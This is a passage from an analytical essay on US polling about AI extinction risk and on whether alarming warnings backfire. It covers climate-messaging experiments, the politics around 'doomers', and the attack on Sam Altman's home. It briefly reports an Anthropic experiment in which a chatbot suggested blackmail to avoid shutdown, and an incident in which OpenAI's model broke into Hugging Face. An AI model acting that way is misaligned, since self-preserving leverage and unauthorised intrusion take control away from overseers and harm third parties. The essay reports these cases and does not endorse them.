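The later surveys were much smaller than the first. YouGov questioned 1,989 people in November 2023, 1,073 in March 2024 (YouGov, 2024), 1,112 in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and 1,099 in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026). With samples of about 1,100, each figure has a margin of error of about ±4 points, and the difference between two of them has a margin of roughly ±5.5. The fall to 37 per cent and the recovery to 45 are therefore probably real, but concern in spring 2026 was about the same as three years earlier.

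Those three years included the Center for AI Safety's statement, Soares and Yudkowsky's book and extensive news coverage. If each warning had permanently raised concern, the share should have risen. Without the warnings, people might have got used to AI and concern might have fallen further, but there is no evidence in the series that the warnings' effects accumulate.

Concern about AI in general rose quickly and then stayed high. Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023. It has hardly changed since, and was again 52 per cent in the latest survey, of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026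 (Pew Research Center, 2026). So a change in public attitudes can last for years, but this one followed the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, when millions of people first used such a system, and coincided with the first big wave of warnings.

### Why different polls give different answers

Headlines often compare polls with different questions. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* and WIOD's *Poll* (2023) report two of the surveys in the next table. The question from October 2025 comes from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post. TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the details of the Politico survey. The last row is from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

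| Date | Pollster | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Monmouth University | How worried people were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race" | 55% very or somewhat worried |
| May 2023 | Quinnipiac University | Whether AI will help or threaten humanity | 54% threaten, 31% help |
| August 2023 | YouGov (voters) | Whether AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said yes |
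| October 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo News | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument (voters) | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First for Politico | How great the risk is that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| Released 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | How concerned people are that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

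Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could be concerned about it, agree that AI could someday threaten humanity, call the risk moderate, and still say that extinction is unlikely. Differences in question wording are therefore enough to explain much of the range from 27 to 78 per cent. YouGov's 46 per cent in April 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent in September 2026 do not show a rise of 27 points, because YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race and Quinnipiac only about AI potentially threatening its survival.

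Answers also depend on what the words bring to mind. In another survey, YouGov found that 41 per cent were concerned about the possibility that "a technology" will end the human race, slightly fewer than the 45 per cent who worried about AI doing so in spring 2026. AI is a technology, so anyone worried about AI ending humanity should also be worried about a technology doing so. The gap is within the margin of error, but if people had consulted a settled view, the share for "a technology" should have been higher.

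A commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* argued that people who know nothing about a subject will still give pollsters an answer, and that such answers are easily swayed and don't lead to action. That is probably too dismissive, since YouGov's results were fairly steady for three years, but it is a good reason to doubt small changes in poll results.

Another commenter on the same post guessed that worry about AI would eventually become a liberal issue, which now looks at least partly right. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose among liberals from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44. Experiments usually find that the same message shifts both groups' views in the same direction, so something besides the warnings probably contributed,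 such as what politicians on each side were saying about AI.

### September 2026

Events in September 2026 show how hard it is to attribute a change in opinion to a message. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic, accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade.

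SmarterArticles reports that the Guardian followed on 9 September with an analysis that contrasted the warnings with the views of sceptics such as Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who called Terminator scenarios a distraction from real issues. It also reports that Vox published an article headlined "The week the AI freakout went mainstream" on 12 September, and that Coxon told the BBC that some colleagues had looked at rural property as part of their contingency plans.

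Several other things happened at about the same time. The news that OpenAI's model had broken into Hugging Face was less than two months old. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and on 11 September, President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. The next day, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed.

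Public First began interviewing for Politico on 13 September, so its figure of 63 per cent reflects Coxon's post, the heads of the companies, Congress, the president, a real incident and whatever people already believed. SmarterArticles concludes that the events "did move the numbers", but the earlier figure it mentions, 53 per cent in October 2025, comes from YouGov's question about how likely destruction was. Public First asked about the size of the risk, so the 10-point gap could come from the wording alone.

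Some of the increase in worry also came before September. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* that the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55 per cent. In Quinnipiac's September poll, the share was 53 per cent, so people's expectations about their own lives seem not to have changed much during a month of warnings about extinction. Opinions about extinction itself may have changed, but Quinnipiac's March release gives no earlier figure to compare with the 73 per cent.

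Coxon's resignation also repeated the argument and gave people evidence of how seriously insiders take the danger. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the warning itself mattered. If the alarm fades as quickly as the effect of a political advertisement, a poll in mid-September would have measured it near its peak.

### Concern, priority and action

Even a lasting rise in concern may not change what people do about AI. In The Argument's poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, far fewer than the share who thought extinction likely. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that AI entered the top ten of Chapman University's annual survey of American fears for the first time in 2026. The highest-ranked AI fears were harm to the political process, in third place, and harm to the economy, in seventh.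 The article mentions no question about extinction, and Chapman collected the answers in the spring, months before Coxon resigned.

Concern about extinction from AI has long competed with people's other fears. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46 per cent were concerned about it, but at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. In a survey of 2,444 adults the same month, Rethink Priorities (2023) found that 42 per cent picked nuclear war as the most likely cause. Even in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting by themselves.

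People agree much more on policy than on priority. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. One respondent, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch, mentioned *The Terminator* but was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. In Witte's terms, he has low self-efficacy, which more fear would not raise.

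SmarterArticles argues that the public believes the warnings but does almost nothing. It cites a London march of about 300 people that the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever organised specifically around AI safety, and notes that AI was not among the 16 worries Gallup measured in a survey of Americans. The march took place in February 2026 and the survey in March, both before Coxon's post, so neither can show how people reacted to it. Gallup also chooses which worries to list, so the omission of AI is weak evidence about what its respondents would have said. The donations and the questions to members of Congress after Coxon's post suggest that some people did act, though nobody has measured how many or for how long.

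Priorities can also change suddenly. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's political data director, compared AI with abortion in a discussion of its poll. Polls had long shown that Americans opposed overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but they gave little idea how much this would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who also took part, asked what would make AI matter as much to voters and worried that it would take a crisis.

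## Do alarming messages about AI cause a backlash?

Some critics fear that alarming messages about AI do more harm than silence would. Frightened people might stop believing the warnings, or believe them and give up. They might also pay less attention to the damage AI already does. Opponents might organise against the people who give the warnings, and someone might turn to violence.

Experiments have found little sign that warnings usually make people disbelieve the danger or forget present harms. The evidence on whether they cause paralysis is more worrying, but it comes from research on climate change. Political resistance and violence are much harder to study with experiments, because researchers can't observe the same period both with and without the warnings.

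### Do dire warnings make people disbelieve?

The best-known evidence that dire messages can backfire comes from climate research. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Feinberg and Willer proposed that many people need to see the world as just, orderly and stable. A forecast that innocent children will suffer threatens this belief, and people can protect it by doubting the forecast.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes a first experiment with 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley. The students said how sceptical they were about global warming and how far they agreed with statements such as "justice always prevails over injustice". They then read a news article that began with facts from the UN's climate panel. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and half read one that ended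 with possible solutions. Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. Those who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming.

In the second experiment, half of 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences about justice prevailing, which was meant to make them think of the world as just. Everyone then watched a video of children in danger from global warming. The volunteers who had unscrambled those sentences were more sceptical about global warming and less willing to reduce their own emissions than the others.

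These experiments were too small to prove much. With about 48 students per ending, a comparison between the endings has a margin of error of about ±0.4 standard deviations, and testing whether the effect depends on belief in a just world means dividing the students into even smaller groups. Willer, Abeles and colleagues, a team that included both original researchers, called the studies underpowered in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021) and proposed to repeat them with 6,860 people. The two endings also differed in whether they offered a solution, so the lack of one may have put readers off more than the fear did.

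Larger experiments have found less sign of a backlash. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, researchers told some of 10,527 people that scientists agree humans are causing climate change, and told others that scientists also agree it is a crisis. The first message made people's estimates of scientific agreement more accurate by 0.47 standard deviations and raised their worry by about 0.05. Adding the crisis claim made the message no more or less effective. Both versions worked better on people with right-leaning views or little trust in climate scientists, the people one would expect to react against them. But telling people that scientists see a crisis is a fairly mild way to alarm them.

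People may expect a backfire more often than one happens. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* tested 60 news articles that readers thought most likely to persuade someone who doesn't believe in climate change, on subjects such as the urgency of action and the economic damage. Climate advocates predicted that the articles would not change sceptics' attitudes, and sceptics predicted that the articles would harden their attitudes. In the experiment, the articles made sceptics more concerned, though the effects on support for climate policies were mixed.

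The experiments on AI with comparison groups also found little evidence of a backlash. Roniger's frightening article raised readers' sense of the risk even though they found it less credible than the hopeful one. The closest thing to a backfire was in AI Impacts' first small poll, which presented each argument with a list of unanswered objections.

A warning can also seem manipulative to people who accept its content. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) asked 521 British adults to rate how manipulative climate headlines were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). The control group gave headlines that portrayed climate change in extreme terms an average of 4.40 and standard ones 3.31. Right-leaning participants found the standard headlines about as manipulative (4.00) as left-leaning participants found the extreme ones (3.99). A calm tone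 may therefore not be enough to seem fair to an audience that already distrusts the subject.

Participants who found the extreme headlines more manipulative were less likely to plan to reduce their emissions, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale for each point of manipulativeness. O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that extreme messages may undermine action. But everyone saw both kinds of headline, so the study can't show how the extreme ones affected people's intentions. The correlation might arise because people who care little about the climate both resent the headlines and have no plans to change.

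Another part of the same experiment supports this second explanation. About half the participants had first watched a short video on emotional manipulation in headlines, such as the switch from "climate crisis" to "climate apocalypse". Psychologists call this inoculation, because it exposes people to a weak dose of a technique so that they can resist it later. The video raised the manipulativeness rating of the extreme headlines by 0.94 points. If that feeling reduced people's intentions at the rate above, the video should have lowered them by

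0.94 × 0.13 ≈ 0.12 points.

Intentions were 0.04 points higher among people who watched the video, with a margin of error of about ±0.11. Unless the video encouraged people in some other way, annoyance at a headline probably has little effect on what they plan to do.

### Do people share the gloom but do less?

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of whether gloomy messages discourage people from acting. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, they tested 11 kinds of climate message on 59,440 people in 63 countries, including one that emphasised the dire effects of climate change. They measured beliefs about climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. Participants could also do a tedious number-checking task that paid for trees to be planted.

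Of the 11 messages, the gloomy one increased people's willingness to share the most, by 12 per cent, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). But people who saw it did less of the tree-planting task. It also backfired on one outcome in one part of the audience, reducing support for climate policy among people who were sceptical about climate change. Most participants were already convinced, since 86 per cent recognised the threat of climate change and 70 per cent supported policies to address it.

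Members of the team attributed the pattern to fatalism in an article on the website Resilience. If we are all doomed, they wrote, it might not matter whether we vote, so we may as well post about the catastrophe for clicks. Their explanation fits the gloomy message but does not easily explain the other results. None of the 11 messages increased tree planting and about half reduced it, so something other than gloom must have put people off. They may have been tired, since reading or writing about the climate for several minutes leaves less patience for checking numbers, whereas sharing a post takes a second.

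The gap between sharing and effort is a practical problem for AI campaigners because they can easily count views. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a video by Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety. The video covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. It flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The climate results suggest that a more frightening title could attract millions more viewers without leading more people to write to a legislator.

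Nobody has run the equivalent of the tree-planting test for AI. Roniger's frightening article slightly raised people's intentions to seek information or talk about the risk. This is some evidence against paralysis, but people can easily state such intentions without acting on them. Paralysis could be a bigger problem for AI than for climate change, because someone worried about the climate can at least fly less, while most people see no way to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

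### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object that warnings about extinction take attention away from harms that AI is already causing. *Nature* argued this in a 2023 editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the same argument in *Scientific American*, in "AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". Their examples are wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers.

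Hanna and Bender think the companies benefit from the distraction. In the summer of 2023, AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments about "the most significant sources of AI risks". Hanna and Bender call these commitments toothless and say they hinted at theoretical dangers instead of stressing real ones. They also accuse the companies' labs of publishing poor research that directs regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They count "existential risk" itself as a fearmongering term, so a more academic tone would not answer their objection. They also called the idea of machines going rogue a fantasy, a claim that is harder to defend since the Hugging Face incident. But they could be right about the distraction even if the danger is real.

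*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tests the part of this argument that concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments on Prolific, with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each time, they randomly assigned people to read nothing or to read five headlines, with their opening lines, about the catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits of AI.

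Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years and how much impact they would have. The table shows how the headlines about catastrophic risks changed these ratings. A dash means the experiment did not produce a comparable figure.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
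| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about 6 or 7 per cent of the width of the five-point scale. When the researchers also asked this question on a ten-point scale in June, the effect was 0.31 points, about 3 per cent of the scale's width, and it was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The effect may therefore be smaller than the five-point results suggest.

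Most ratings of present harms rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines distracted people. Only the increase in February was significant after the correction. The exception was in May, when people who had read about catastrophic risks thought that present harms would matter less. Their ratings fell by 0.42, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

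The fall did not appear again in June. A simple average of the two results is about −0.15 points on the ten-point scale, with a margin of error of about ±0.2. The results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half of the May participants were British, and each May participant rated one statement of each type, while those in June rated all the statements. Either difference might explain the gap. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, but they can't rule out a small effect on how serious people think present harms are.

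Whichever headlines they read, including those about extinction, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They expected both kinds of harm to have a similar impact if they happened.

The experiments are less informative about long exposure. Participants read five headlines and answered questions immediately, with no follow-up weeks later. A year of front-page stories about extinction might have a different effect. The experiments also took place in early and mid-2024, when YouGov's surveys found concern about extinction near its lowest, so the results may not hold after the resignations and summits of September 2026.

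The survey experiments also leave out the part of the argument that matters most to Hanna and Bender, the effect on regulators. A survey respondent can rate both extinction and deepfakes higher, because raising one rating doesn't require lowering the other, but a legislative committee has limited time. If it has ten days for hearings on AI and spends six on extinction, it has four left for discrimination, wage theft and everything else, even if every member is more worried about those subjects than before. Research funders and newspaper editors have the same problem. Records of hearings, grants and bills before and after May 2023 would test this claim better than any survey experiment.

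Politics can also cause distraction. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, which promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money going into opposing camps has polarised the field. She said policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or resist, even though the technology's effects on civil rights need more attention.

### "Doomers" and their opponents

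Opponents of warnings about AI often call the people who give them "doomers". These opponents include super PACs, American committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. In the spring of 2026, super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump were accusing "doomers" of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative view of AI and started his own super PAC.

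The accusation about Anthropic draws on real connections. Two of the largest donors to AI safety, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in the company. Anthropic replies that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, Anthropic included. From the other side, the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo complains that many people in AI safety are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt them.

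It isn't clear how much of this opposition is a reaction to alarm. Companies that want to avoid regulation would probably spend money to fight a calm campaign for the same laws. But if a campaigner who says "we are all going to die" also supports independent safety testing, opponents can attack the prediction, which is easier than attacking the testing. Voters might then start to see the testing as extreme, although polls so far show broad support for it in both parties.

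Alarm has also attracted allies from across the political spectrum. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, told the newspaper that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders had all endorsed a declaration of priorities for AI policy. Labour unions and a conservative think tank signed it too. Not all of these supporters worry about extinction, and the declaration made broader demands, such as accountability for AI companies. Opponents still call the coalition "doomers", though the label describes it poorly.

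Safety groups' use of paid influencers may create more suspicion. By the spring of 2026 the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety, and it said on its application form that it planned to spend $100,000 a month. A programme in Berkeley supported experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60 per cent of their content in that time was about AI's effects on society, which could mean job losses as well as catastrophe.

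ControlAI, a British non-profit, has received far more views through paid collaborations than on its own YouTube channel. All the videos on its channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration had received 1.6 million. It also sponsored an episode of the popular science series *SciShow*, which received 1.8 million views. The show's host, Hank Green, has said that he leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill us, though he takes the other views seriously.

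Sponsorship of warnings supports the suspicion that wealthy donors have manufactured public concern, which is one of Leicht's reasons for opposing a movement. Viewers who discover that someone paid for a warning may also trust the next one less. Sponsorship doesn't make a warning false, though, and the industry's committees also spend heavily.

O'Boyle and colleagues' experiment suggests how opponents could exploit this. Their video made people more suspicious of extreme climate headlines but hardly changed the rating of standard ones (3.31 without the video, 3.33 with it). An advertisement that taught viewers to recognise "doomer" tactics might similarly damage alarmist warnings about AI more than academic ones.

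### Are the warnings advertising?

Sacks complains about the warnings as someone who wants the AI industry to grow, whereas the people who suspect they are marketing dislike the AI companies. Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, makes the case for suspicion in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026). He accepts that the danger may be real, but argues that a company seeking a trillion-dollar stock market listing has to persuade investors that its technology is extraordinarily powerful, and that saying it could end civilisation helps do so. Such warnings may also convince customers that the technology can handle everyday tasks such as email.

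Serazio's examples include Coxon, who wrote when resigning from Anthropic that the danger was "not a marketing stunt". In Serazio's view, a warning can help sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it to. That makes the argument hard to refute, because evidence of sincerity doesn't count against it. It also means the argument doesn't show whether the warning is true.

There are reasons to doubt that fear sells much AI. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. If companies thought warnings of extinction attracted customers, their commercials would presumably include them. Serazio calls AI deeply unpopular, and Sacks blames the warnings for that. Both can be right only if the warnings impress investors while putting off consumers. That is possible, but a sales pitch that makes most of the public want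 stricter rules also hurts the companies using it.

The suspicion can weaken warnings even if it is mistaken, and about a quarter of Americans shared it in Politico's September poll. An employee's resignation is less likely to arouse it than a chief executive's speech, and an incident that embarrasses a company is even less likely to.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most serious criticism of alarming messages is that they lead to violence. This criticism became prominent after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 10 April 2026. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), which includes an FBI agent's sworn statement, alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas and threw the lit device at 3.37 a.m., setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. No injuries were reported. It also alleges that at about 5 a.m. he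 struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards that he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside.

According to the statement, police found incendiary devices, kerosene and a document on him. The document opposed AI and said the writer had killed or tried to kill Altman. It also listed the names and addresses of other people in the industry, and one part concerned "our impending extinction".

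Moreno-Gama, 20, faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that covers incendiary devices. He is presumed innocent unless convicted, as the Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) notes. In May he pleaded not guilty to state charges that include attempted murder and attempted arson, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026).

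His public defender, Diamond Ward, attributes his actions to a mental health crisis. In April she called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). At a July hearing, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution. Ward said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, but that the defence was not pursuing that option at the time. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported.

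PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems, told the authorities that Moreno-Gama was not a member but had posted on its online forum two years earlier, according to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026). Artvoice's *Daniel Moreno-Gama Was Arrested Outside OpenAI With Kerosene And A Hit List* (2026) reports that the group banned him from the forum after the attack and said that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for".

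Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a Substack account in the accused man's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Altman wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", apparently thinking of a critical magazine article about him published days earlier. But he also said that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and asked everyone to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

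Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, describes how warnings might lead to violence. People who think the end of the world is near may tolerate more risk and feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply, which makes them more willing to support or commit extreme acts to prevent it. Abrams points to the Islamic State, which used a vision of the end times to create urgency, and to Ted Kaczynski, who believed modern technology was leading to disaster and carried out bombings over nearly 20 years. Abrams also mentions the Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity.

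These cases show that apocalyptic beliefs and violence sometimes occur together, but Abrams chose cases in which violence happened, so they can't show how often the beliefs cause it. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans, or roughly 100 million adults, believed that they were living in the end times. Almost none of them have attacked anyone. The attack on Altman's home is one more case of the two occurring together. If the defence is right about the accused man's psychosis, the warnings may have influenced what he fixated on without being what made him dangerous.

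But the peacefulness of nearly everyone who hears a warning doesn't prove that warnings are harmless. Suppose that warnings about extinction reach 100 million people and make each of them one in 50 million more likely to attack someone. The expected number of extra attacks is

100,000,000 × (1 / 50,000,000) = 2.

No survey experiment could detect such a small change in each person, but two attacks could kill people and badly damage a campaign. Nobody knows whether the real figure is higher, lower or zero. Lehane can't show that the warnings caused the attack, though people who give warnings can't rule out contributing to one.

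Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone still has a strong reason to say so. Staying silent would deny the public information about a danger that affects them and leave decisions about it to the companies. Abrams largely accepts this and says that industry leaders must be open about the risks. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to describe the risks, and Abrams recommends presenting facts instead of appealing to fear.

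A sober tone may not make as much difference as Abrams hopes. Abrams's examples of apocalyptic rhetoric include Anthropic's call to slow AI development so that humans don't lose control, and Altman's remark to the Senate that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Neither is especially vivid. If people become violent because they believe humanity may soon end, a calm article can convey that belief as well as a frightening one.

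An academic warning has the advantage of stating uncertainty, since someone who reads that extinction is possible has less reason for desperation than someone who reads that it is certain. A writer can also explain that violence would not help, because killing one executive would leave the other companies building the same systems and make it easier to dismiss people who ask for laws. But proposing lawful remedies does not guarantee that readers will reject violence. According to Ward, Moreno-Gama had himself been publicly advocating peaceful measures against the danger of AI.
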